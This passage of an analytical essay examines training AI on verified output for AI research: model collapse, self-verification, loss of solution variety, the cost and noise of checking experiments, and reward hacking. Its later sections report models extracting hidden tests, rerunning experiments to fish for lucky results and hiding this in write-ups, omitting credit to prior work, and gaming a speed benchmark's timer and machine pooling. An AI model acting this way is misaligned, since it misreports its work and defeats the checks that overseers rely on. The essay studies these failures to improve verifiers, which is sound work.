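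Whether this limits a model to its verifier's knowledge, and so weakens the argument, depends on the kind of verifier. A proof checker applies exact rules, so it can accept a correct proof that no person or model has ever seen, and training against it doesn't pull a model towards any mistaken belief. A grading model's judgments can be mistaken, and a benchmark reflects somebody's judgment about what to measure. Many of the checks in AI research also depend on such judgments. If a small experiment consistently favors methods that stop working at larger scale, repeated training could make a model very good at finding those methods.

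In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) show what can happen when a check is exact but measures the wrong thing. They put four coding models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, through five rounds of fine-tuning, each on 5,000 generated samples. One of their filters kept only code that compiled, meaning that Python could read it as a valid program. This filter couldn't remove valid programs that did the wrong thing. Every model got worse with every filter they tried. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, solved 37.2% of the problems on a standard coding test before the fine-tuning. After five rounds, it solved 4.3% with no filter and 9.8% with the compile filter. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened with good tests of correctness.

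A stricter check isn't always better either. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies linear regression with a perfect verifier that accepts any answer within a chosen distance of the truth. Shortening that distance sometimes made the model worse, mainly when training could change only some of its parameters. A stricter verifier accepts fewer examples, and these may mostly be ones the model already gets right, so it would learn little from them.

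They also found that some randomness in the model's answers helps. If the model always gives its best guess, the verifier can only keep or discard that guess, but if the answers vary, some will be closer to the truth by luck, and the verifier can keep those. Each round of training removes a roughly constant fraction of the original error if the model can change all of its parameters, the verifier is strict relative to the amount of randomness, and enough answers pass. This is much better than merely avoiding collapse, but it depends on a verifier that measures error perfectly.

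### When the model is its own verifier

If good verifiers are hard to build, one alternative is to let the model judge itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a maths model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered each problem 32 times, and training rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer, without using an answer key.

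At first this worked well. On two sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as one trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the performance that ordinary RLVR eventually achieved. At its best, it roughly doubled its original score on new problems with each training set. Then, after about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, its accuracy collapsed while its reward rose sharply. It had started writing strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because all 32 attempts at a problem agreed, they all earned the reward.

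The early gains make sense because the most common of 32 answers is right more often than a single answer. Training taught the model to give that answer more reliably, which brought out ability it already had. But agreement isn't correctness, and the easiest way to agree with yourself is to always give the same answer. (A model can also exploit a flaw in an outside verifier, but here no outside verifier existed.)

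Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the right moment, using correct answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems to see when accuracy peaked.
- They took the most common answers from the original model, before any training, and kept those as a fixed answer key. Training stayed stable and the results were about as good.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This put off the collapse for at least three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on the whole set with correct answers.

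The fixed answer key is the most revealing of these, because it prevented collapse even though the model had written it and many of its answers were wrong. The model could no longer change the key by changing its own answers, so giving the same answer to every question was no longer a way to score well. A check can therefore be quite inaccurate and still prevent this kind of collapse, as long as training can't alter it. But a fixed key made from the model's old answers adds no new information, so the gains should eventually run out. To keep improving, the model needs a check that does add information, such as running code, where the result doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

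Song and colleagues found a related problem when their coding models scored their own programs. In the clearest case, the scores went up while the programs got worse. They proved that if a model ends up giving all of its own output the same score, filtering has no effect. In the purity formula, t then equals f, and the accepted data is no better than the raw output. Still, outside checks aren't always better, because a check can be independent of the model and measure the wrong thing. After five rounds, self-scoring had preserved more of Qwen2.5-Coder's ability than the compile filter on one coding test, and less on another.

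### Getting more accurate but less varied

RLVR can cause a different problem, where the model gets more accurate but its correct answers become more alike. This differs from the usual model collapse because the model improves on the tasks it trained for. The loss of variety could still matter a lot for research, where an unusual approach is sometimes the only one that works.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a network so that no two connected points match. Their verifier identifies which solution the model found as well as whether it is correct. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different:

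variety = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that use solution 1, and so on. A model's variety is 0.5 if it splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions, and 0.18 if it uses one solution for 90% of them and the other for the rest.

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem with three versions of RLVR reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of the 15 cases. The drop was largest on Python problems. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After one version of RLVR, it could do so for only 22.

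This happens even though the verifier gives every correct solution the same reward. Suppose a model finds one solution 60% of the time and another 40%. The first is rewarded more often, so training strengthens it more. The model then produces it even more often, and training strengthens it further. A solution that has become very rare hardly ever turns up in the sampled attempts, so training has almost no chance to bring it back, much as obscure facts vanish in model collapse.

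Seven leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, also showed very little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts at one set of 128 coloring problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different solutions on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 500 attempts found between one and four of them. Asking a leading model more times may therefore produce few new ideas. These results don't prove that RLVR caused the lack of variety, because d'Aliberti and colleagues couldn't test the models before their RL training.

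Filtering that is too selective can also reduce variety. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), keeping only the highest-scoring 5% of samples made variety collapse, and generating more samples to choose from didn't fix it. Adding older data slowed the loss. A research team that trained a model only on its most successful experiments might run into the same problem.

Some loss of variety is harmless. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains that a model's output can become more predictable because the model has stopped making mistakes, stopped phrasing the same idea in different ways, or lost a useful method. Only the last is harmful, and the usual measures of randomness don't distinguish between the three. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that RLVR does expand the range of problems a model can solve, but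 training continues long after it has stopped helping, and the loss of variety hides the gain.

The problem also seems to be treatable. d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training the model on all of them equally, so a solution found once counted as much as one found a thousand times. This improved both accuracy and variety. The method requires a verifier that can recognise when two solutions are really different, which is easy for colorings and much harder for research ideas. Two simpler measures also helped. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone, and making a model's sampling more random sometimes uncovered new solutions but somewhat reduced accuracy.

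### What carries over to large models

The exact numbers in this research mostly don't apply to language models. The 37% of variance left after 100 generations, the error limit of 1.64 and the rule that half of the accepted data must be correct all come from bell curves, straight lines or questions with two answers. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be a single "true model" to converge on for something as complex as language. A company couldn't use these formulas to predict how many rounds of self-training it can safely run.

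Most of the theory describes models that imitate accepted output, whereas models trained with RLVR also learn from rejected attempts. Shafayat and colleagues call it an open question how far the earlier findings about model collapse apply to RLVR. Those findings apply more directly to fine-tuning on filtered answers, which DeepSeek also used.

Training on verified output can improve large models too, and DeepSeek's results are much stronger evidence for this than any theorem about linear models. Replacing real data with unfiltered output probably harms large models as well, but companies can easily avoid this by keeping their old data. The output of today's leading models lacks variety, although the before-and-after evidence that RLVR causes this comes from much smaller models.

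A model's long-run drift towards its verifier's mistakes is the hardest result to judge. Yi and colleagues demonstrated it only in simple models and small experiments, but the mechanism is general. The drift would be hard to notice in practice because a slightly biased verifier produces real gains at first. To detect when those gains start to reverse, a company needs a separate, more trustworthy check that it doesn't train on. Shafayat and colleagues used the correct answers to about 170 maths problems. In AI research, the check could be full-scale experiments.

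## How cheap and reliable is it to check AI research work?

The second premise is that computers can check the outcomes of AI research cheaply, which is clearly true of some of the work. How widely it holds depends on how much each check costs, how long the result takes, how much the result varies by chance (noise), and how closely the measured outcome matches the one researchers want.

The table gives rough ratings. Its costs are based on $4 per hour for an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) implies this rate by equating $10,000 with about 2,500 H100-hours.

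| Work to be checked | Cost of one check | Delay | Noise | Gap between measurement and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Low | Minutes, or longer for huge proofs | None | The proved statement may not be the one that matters |
| Code, by automatic tests | Under a cent to a few cents | Seconds to minutes | Low | Tests try only some inputs |
| Code speed | Cents | Seconds to minutes | Low, and cheap to average out | Small, if the output is still right |
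| New training method, in a small model | A few dollars | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Often as large as the gain | May fail on other data or in larger models |
| New training method, at full scale | $100,000 to many millions | Days to months | Rarely measured | Small |

### Proofs and tests

A formal proof is one that a proof checker such as Isabelle can read. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) explains that such proofs suit AI well because the checker will reject any nonsense a model writes. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so a false proof has almost no chance of getting through.

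AI has made these proofs much less work to write. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. The project restated what those tests check as properties of the compiled programs, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 places where a test enters a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of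 Proofs* (2026), produced 180 million lines of proof. The proof checker Rocq could check all of it, though it was too long for anyone to read.

The guarantee covers only crashes, so a program can satisfy it and still give wrong answers. It also applies only to a mathematical model of one kind of chip running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread.

This gap exists for every formal proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), an analysis of AI-written proofs about code, gives an extreme example in which the condition to be proved is defined as true for every number. The checker will accept such a proof even though it is meaningless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the Theorem project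 supports their argument.

The gap is smallest where people agreed long ago on exactly what statement to prove. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1995, was 129 pages long and took experts months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a version for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, using about six billion tokens. A separate program confirmed that the theorem Claude proved matched the statement in Lean's standard mathematics library. New training software has no such standard statement to compare against.

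Automatic tests take less work to write than proofs but miss more bugs. While working on the proofs, Claude found library bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar case at Anthropic, where an engineer asked Claude to translate the company's agent software into a formal language. This led to 16 code changes that fixed real bugs. Tests are still good enough for a lot of training, as DeepSeek's results show, but they have a much higher false positive rate than a proof checker.

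Proofs also apply to only a small part of AI research. They can show that a training program won't crash, or that a faster version computes the same thing as a slower one. But someone has to train a model to find out whether a new training method produces a better one.

### Code speed

Making code faster is close to the ideal case for the argument. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal research model had sped up more than 30 open-source models by about four times on average, in just under four weeks. Biologists use these models to predict and design molecules, but AI companies face the same task when they speed up their own models.

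A speed test takes little compute and measures nearly what the company wants. It needs a second check that the output is still correct, since the easiest way to make a program faster is to skip some of the work. Noise is hardly a problem. If timings vary by 5% from run to run, a fourfold speed-up is obvious after one run, and a developer can detect a 2% speed-up by repeating the test about a hundred times. Training experiments often produce gains as small as 2%, but each repeat takes far more compute.

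### An experiment with a fixed metric

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research when a computer can score the result. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, which resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak "teacher" had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong "student" had 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered:

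gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the best possible score is 80%, the gap recovered is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different and deliberately vague research direction. The agents came up with ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

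This strongly supports the premise, but the researchers chose the problem because it was easy to check. They picked small models so that each training run would take less than two hours. They also put what they call substantial effort into making the datasets hard to game, and the $18,000 doesn't include the cost of that work.

The 0.97 score also overstates how close the agents came to the goal. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tested the agents' two best methods on new kinds of data. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on code. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple way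 of reading the model's preferences was at fault, and they tried only one method, so this is weak evidence that the ideas fail at scale. It is better evidence that a method can do very well on a cheap check and still need more expensive testing.

### Why noise makes experiments expensive

A model trained twice with the same recipe gets two slightly different scores, because each run starts from random numbers (set by a "seed") and takes the data in a random order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this by rerunning one recipe, changing only the seed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the variance that papers usually report, which comes only from the limited number of test questions.

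So a new method that scores higher than the old one may just have been lucky. The remedy is to run both methods several times and compare the averages. Let d be the true gain and s the standard deviation between runs. The average of n runs has variance s²/n, so the difference between two averages has variance 2s²/n. At the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 of its standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. This means d = 2.8 × √(2s²/n), which rearranges to:

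runs per method ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Detecting a gain equal to the noise takes 16 runs per method. Detecting a gain half that size takes 63, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, measured scores that varied by about 5 percentage points from run to run. With that much variation, proving a 5-point gain would take 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain would take 44, and a 2-point gain would take about 99. Many published RL gains are about 2 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of whether speech models work equally well for different accents, found that one comparison would need 94 runs per method, which it called "more than anyone will train".

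The next table shows what a comparison of two methods would cost. The fine-tuning run is from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where each training run took about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip similar to the H100. The other figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, a standard rule of thumb, and 400 trillion useful operations per second on each H100.

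| Training run | One run | Gain equal to the noise (32 runs) | Gain half the noise (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of fine-tuning | $2 | $64 | $252 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | $2,200 | $69,000 | $273,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | $133,000 | $4.3 million | $16.8 million |
| 100 times more computing than the row above | $13 million | $427 million | $1.7 billion |

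A company can afford to repeat the runs in the first row thousands of times, but nobody would pay the cost in the bottom right-hand corner to test a single idea. Time is also a constraint. On 1,000 H100s, one run would take about 33 hours in the third row and more than four months in the last row.

A company that tests many ideas against the same baseline can save runs by measuring the baseline thoroughly once. Each new idea then needs only about 8 runs to detect a gain equal to the noise. The company can also save runs by testing several changes together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 combinations of design choices, each switched on or off, in small language models. It ran each combination at least twice, so every run helped to measure every choice.

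The choice of metric matters too. That study measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and found a run-to-run standard deviation of only 0.0036 nats (the unit of loss). Researchers can therefore use loss to detect small improvements that they would miss in a benchmark score. But they want models that do useful work, and lower loss is only a proxy for that.

### Does training data need this much certainty?

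Researchers need this many runs to be confident about one method, but a model may be able to learn from thousands of experiments even if each result is uncertain.

Suppose that 10% of a model's proposed methods raise the score by one standard deviation of the noise between training runs, and the rest do nothing. The check that uses the least compute trains one model with the new method and one with the old, and accepts the new method if it scores higher. This accepts 76% of the real improvements and 50% of the useless methods, so only 14% of the accepted methods are real improvements. With 16 runs per method and the usual significance test, the check accepts 80% of the real improvements and 2.5% of the useless methods, so 78% of the accepted methods are real improvements.

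The careful check would produce much better data for fine-tuning, but it needs 400 training runs for each real improvement it accepts, compared with 26 for the less careful check. RLVR tolerates random errors better than fine-tuning does, so a company using RLVR might do better with many noisy comparisons than with a few precise ones.

This supports the argument, but only if the errors stay random. An agent that can rerun an experiment and submit the luckiest result can use noise to score well. A company also still needs the careful check when it decides which method to use in its next large model.

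### When small results fail at large scale

Running a small experiment many times shows only that a method works in small models. The method might do nothing in a large model, for example because it fixes a weakness that larger models don't have, or because another part of the large model cancels out its effect.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found a case of the second kind. Starting training from smaller random numbers reduced the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. If both models had the run-to-run noise measured in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, detecting the first gain would take one run per method, and detecting the second would take 23. The researchers traced the smaller gain to two other features of the model's design, and removing those features restored it. The idea was sound,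 but making it work at a larger size took more research.

Small experiments can also lead a verifier to reject good ideas. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studied Canon layers, a small addition to the standard transformer design. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the differences between random seeds, even though the researchers had tuned every model carefully. Larger runs, including some with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, showed gains of 1.3 to 2.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

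Small experiments could often underrate methods whose advantage grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured language model improvements whose benefits stay about the same at every scale. Together, these improvements made a limited difference, and a handful of them accounted for most of it. That leaves room for bigger gains from methods that help more at larger scales.

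Other results have carried over well. Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods also worked in models up to 4.7 times larger and on a benchmark the agents had not used. The range of problems makes this encouraging, but the gap in size between the models used in cheap experiments and leading models is much larger than 4.7 times.

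We don't have a good estimate of how often small-scale results fail to hold at larger scales. The published cases aren't a random sample, because researchers seldom write papers about ideas that stopped working and AI companies keep most of their large experiments private. The cases above show that small tests can overrate an idea or underrate it. They also suggest a partial remedy, which is to test an idea at several scales and see whether the gain grows or shrinks before paying for a large run.

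The cost of a full-scale test depends on which stage of training the idea changes. In the same line of research, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix misbehavior in an early version of the larger model Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That solution used only about 2,000 training examples, so each attempt could start from a model that Anthropic had already paid to train. But testing a new design for the model itself, or a new way of choosing pretraining data, means training a model from the beginning.

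### How computing power limits the supply of data

For proofs, tests and code speed, the supply of verified data depends mostly on how many good attempts a model can generate. For training experiments, it depends on how many the company can run:

number of comparisons = available chip-hours / (runs per comparison × chip-hours per run)

If each comparison needs 32 runs, one million H100-hours, worth about $4 million, would pay for 62,500 comparisons using 30-minute runs, but not quite one using models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Better ideas would need fewer runs, because larger gains are easier to detect. But once the chips are fully in use, proposing ideas ten times as fast would not produce more verified results.

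Many research tasks fall between these extremes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments, allows 40 H100-hours per attempt, or about $160. At that rate, a million chip-hours would allow 25,000 attempts. That many would be useful for training, though DeepSeek's model made more than 200 times as many in its main training run.

Each experiment can provide more training data than a single verdict. Automated researchers record every failed idea and dead end, and Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on these logs. The logs would supply some of what published papers leave out, and collecting them would take almost no extra work because the agents create them anyway. But they would mostly describe small experiments, whose results may not hold in larger models.

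At the largest scale, companies may not know how noisy their results are. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that training large language models repeatedly with different seeds is too expensive, and proposes using the variation between the last few saved versions of a model from a single run instead. This is practical, but *What Broke & Why* warns that researchers can determine how many runs a comparison needs only from the spread between independent runs.

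There is some evidence of these limits inside AI companies. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents are helping its researchers write code faster and run more experiments. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than either of these, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

More efficient training would ease the limit. If a company halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But if it uses the savings to train a better model, a full-scale test takes as much computing as before. In a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips hardly grows, the supply of verified experiments would therefore depend on how well small experiments predict the results of full-scale ones.

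## What happens when models satisfy the verifier without doing the work?

A verifier's error rates depend on the outputs it judges. If wrong attempts contain ordinary mistakes, a decent test suite might accept 2% of them. But RLVR rewards a model for every output the verifier accepts, including the wrong ones, so training pushes the model towards the kinds of wrong output that pass. Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a model scores well with the verifier without accomplishing the intended task.

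### Why training makes a verifier's errors more common

Suppose a model attempts a programming task 1,000 times. It writes 100 correct programs, 890 wrong ones that fail the tests, and 10 wrong ones that pass by a trick, such as recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. The verifier accepts 10 of the 900 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 1.1%, and 91% of the programs it accepts are correct.

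The company then trains the model until it imitates the accepted programs perfectly. The model now solves the task 91% of the time and uses the trick the other 9%. Its only wrong programs are the ones that use the trick, and the verifier accepts all of them. The false positive rate has therefore risen from 1.1% to 100% without any change to the tests.

The training was still worthwhile on this task because the solve rate rose from 10% to 91%. On a harder task, the model might write one correct program and 10 tricks in 1,000 attempts, and the same training would produce a model that cheats 91% of the time. RLVR could make this worse because it tends to strengthen whichever accepted output is already more common, which is also why it reduces the variety of correct solutions. Tricks also transfer more easily than solutions, since a way to read the answer key may work on hundreds of problems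 while a correct program solves only one.

Leading models can find ways to satisfy a verifier without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

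METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. That fits the arithmetic above, in which cheating matters most where honest success is rare.

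METR's result shows that cheating is common, but not that RLVR caused it, and METR believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate. The clearest demonstration that training can cause cheating still comes from Shafayat and colleagues. They rewarded a maths model for agreeing with itself, and it ended up giving almost every problem the same answer.

A related worry is that RLVR makes models try to satisfy the grader for its own sake. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied a test devised by Apollo Research and OpenAI to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The test uses made-up documents to teach the model what its grader favors and what another authority favors, such as users or the law, and then measures which one the model tries to satisfy. RLVR didn't make Olmo favor the grader, which suggests the effect may not be universal,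 though this was a small project on one model. Reward hacking can happen even without this effect, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can carry out an AI research project from idea to analysis. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The task was to invent a post-training method, a way of improving a model after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing one. The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people that uses error messages to give a model feedback on every token.

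Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours. Neither had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

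Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

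The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, though they did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the cause, people had to check every result.

By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but never said that its method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score, so these models struggled both to find a good idea and to implement one.

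This is one task built around one paper, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. The results are weak evidence about how soon AI will make discoveries like SDPO, but much stronger evidence that a score can't be taken at face value. A verifier that checked only the scores would have rewarded Astra's recall as a discovery, and might have rewarded Fable 5's reruns as an improvement.

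### How reruns make a useless method look good

Suppose a method does nothing, and its scores vary from run to run along a bell curve around the baseline's average. If an agent runs it N times and reports the best run, the chance that all N scores fall below some value x is:

chance that the best score is below x = (chance that one score is below x)^N

If each run has a 0.933 chance of scoring below a certain point, the chance that all ten runs score below it is about 50% (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). On a bell curve, that point is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best of ten runs typically makes a useless method look 1.5 standard deviations better than it is.

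| Runs of a useless method | Typical apparent gain, in standard deviations | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |

The last column comes from counting runs. With ten runs of the useless method and one of the baseline, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the baseline's run is best only one time in 11.

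*What Broke & Why* measured 5 points of noise. With that much noise, the best of ten runs would typically show a 7.5-point gain even without any real improvement, which is far more than many published gains in AI research.

Reruns also make a check that uses little compute nearly useless as a source of training data. In the earlier example, 10% of a model's proposed methods bring a gain as large as the noise. With one run per method, 14% of the accepted methods were real improvements. If the agent can submit the best of ten runs for each method, the check accepts 99% of the real improvements and 91% of the useless methods. Only 11% of the accepted methods are then real improvements, barely more than the 10% it would get by accepting everything, and the agent has used up to ten times as much compute.

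A stricter test helps less than it might seem to if an agent can retake it. If a test accepts 2.5% of useless methods, an agent submitting only useless methods will pass at least once in ten tries 22% of the time. Even without any dishonesty, a company that tries ten different useless ideas once each and keeps the best will see the same apparent gain of 1.5 standard deviations.

Training on these "successes" would teach a model to rerun experiments until one succeeds by chance, and because rerunning helps on every noisy task, training would reinforce it across all of them. The model would also learn some false beliefs about which methods work, but these would partly cancel out over many tasks because which useless method gets lucky is mostly chance. DeepSeek's version of RLVR credits every part of a successful attempt equally, so the plan to keep rerunning and the write-up that omits it would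 get as much credit as the real work.

Even speed tests, where noise is normally a minor problem, are vulnerable if the agent can choose when and where to run them. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task in which models had to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 started from the record-holding program, which took 1.98 seconds. The scoring program measured a 22.0% improvement, but after the researchers removed the gaming from the best run and timed the result 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%.

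Part of the difference came from Fable moving work to before the timer started. Fable also resubmitted programs repeatedly to get a faster machine, which it called a "machine-lottery strategy". In one run it did this for about 60 rounds. The scoring system guarded against this by pooling all timings of identical code, but in another run Fable got round the pooling by submitting trivially different copies, so that each counted as new.

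The remaining 7.6% was a real record. Fable had started training on smaller images and increased their size later, which people had done for other image tasks but not in the public record attempts for this one. A single run can therefore contain both a good idea and several tricks, and rejecting the whole run would discard the idea. In many cases the tricks began after Fable had finished what it considered the legitimate work and received an automatic message to keep improving. An RL environment that requires progress until the budget runs out may therefore encourage cheating. Fulcrum's researchers suspect that RLVR caused the behavior, but they didn't test this.

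### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

A model can also satisfy a verifier without trying to exploit it, because tests check only some of what people want from code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts, and these four reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 real problems without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

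Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The maintainers weren't just rejecting changes that needed finishing touches, because METR got a similar result when it counted as acceptable any change they rated more than 80% of the way there.

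The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do better. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when they were released.

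How well tests filter training data depends on what a company counts as correct. They work fairly well if the company only wants programs that produce the right output. But about half of the accepted examples in METR's sample were bad for a company that wants code other people and agents can build on. More RL against the same tests wouldn't fix this, because a clean solution and a messy one earn the same reward.

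Reed concludes from this gap that an AI system improving itself against benchmarks would appear to approach superintelligence while its gains failed to carry over outside the lab. METR's evidence shows only that benchmark scores overstate usefulness, not that usefulness has stopped rising. An AI company can also notice when bad code slows its own research. It is less able to notice poor performance in skills it doesn't use itself, which are Reed's main concern.

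Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that also works. This seems to be less of a problem on SWE-bench Verified, which people screened for such tests. METR's maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests rejected a valid solution.

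### Making verifiers harder to fool

One remedy is to score the final result on a hidden test set. In TasteVal, the model receives its score on a validation set while it works, but its final score comes from separate test data, so exploiting a quirk of the validation set doesn't raise the final score. This works only if the test data stays hidden, and Sol's attempts to extract information about hidden tests show that models may try to uncover it.

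A hidden test set doesn't correct for luck in training. If one of ten identical runs produces a slightly better model, that model may also do better on new questions, even though the method that produced it is useless. The way to detect this is to rerun the method from the beginning and ignore the earlier scores. The new runs should start automatically once the agent has submitted its method, and all of them should count, because otherwise the agent can pick the best of those too.

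Another remedy is to have a second model audit the work, and it helps if the auditor can see how the first model got its results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a study of 135 papers by AI agents, 114 of which had integrity defects, and notes that checking only the final manuscript has limits. A paper that reports one good run looks the same whether the agent did one run or ten, but an auditor with the logs can see how many it did.

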